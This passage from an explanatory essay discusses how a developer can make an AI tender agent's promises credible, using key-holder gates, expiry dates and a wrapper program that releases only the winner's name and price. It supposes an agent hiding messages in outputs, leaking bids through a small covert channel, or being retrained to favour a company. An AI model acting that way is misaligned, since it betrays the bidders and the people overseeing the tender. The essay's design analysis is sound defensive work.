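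An expiry date, like TEE_HEE's seven days, is a simpler limit. The gate might last until one month after the tender, after which the developer regains full control. A mistaken rule or an obstructive holder could do only temporary harm. But the promise is credible only until that date, and a firm's old bid can stay useful to rivals for longer, because they could use it to guess the firm's next one. The agent should therefore delete the bids before the gate expires, and the gate has to cover the deletion program too.

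### Binding only the named promise

A developer could also bind itself to only one narrow promise, but it would gain little freedom over other changes. For example, the tender agent's gate might cover only the rule that no bid leaves the system before the award. A model does not store this rule in a separate part of its weights, so a fix to how it handles currencies could also make it more likely to reveal bids early. The holders would therefore still have to examine every change.

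It is better to enforce a promise of secrecy in a program around the model. In the protected negotiations that Stephenson and colleagues proposed, for example, the program gives the two sides only the final agreement, according to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). Stephenson and colleagues found that features such as budget caps and minimum conditions for accepting a deal can help the arrangement tolerate a fairly wide range of errors by the agents.

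For the hospital's tender, the program could accept encrypted bids, let the agent compare them, and release only the winner's name and price after the deadline. The program would copy the price from the winning bid, so the agent could not hide a message in it. With eight bidders, the agent's choice of a name could convey at most three bits (2³ = 8), far too little to reveal the building firm's exact price. The key holders would guard this short program and the keys to the bids. The developer could retrain the model without asking them, because even a model trained to leak the price would have almost no way to do it.

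However, the program protects only promises that a few simple rules can express. A retrained agent could still award the contract to a company that the developer favoured, and no short program can check whether the agent judged the bids fairly. To protect a promise to judge bids fairly, the firm would still need the holders to control the weights, which would delay repairs.
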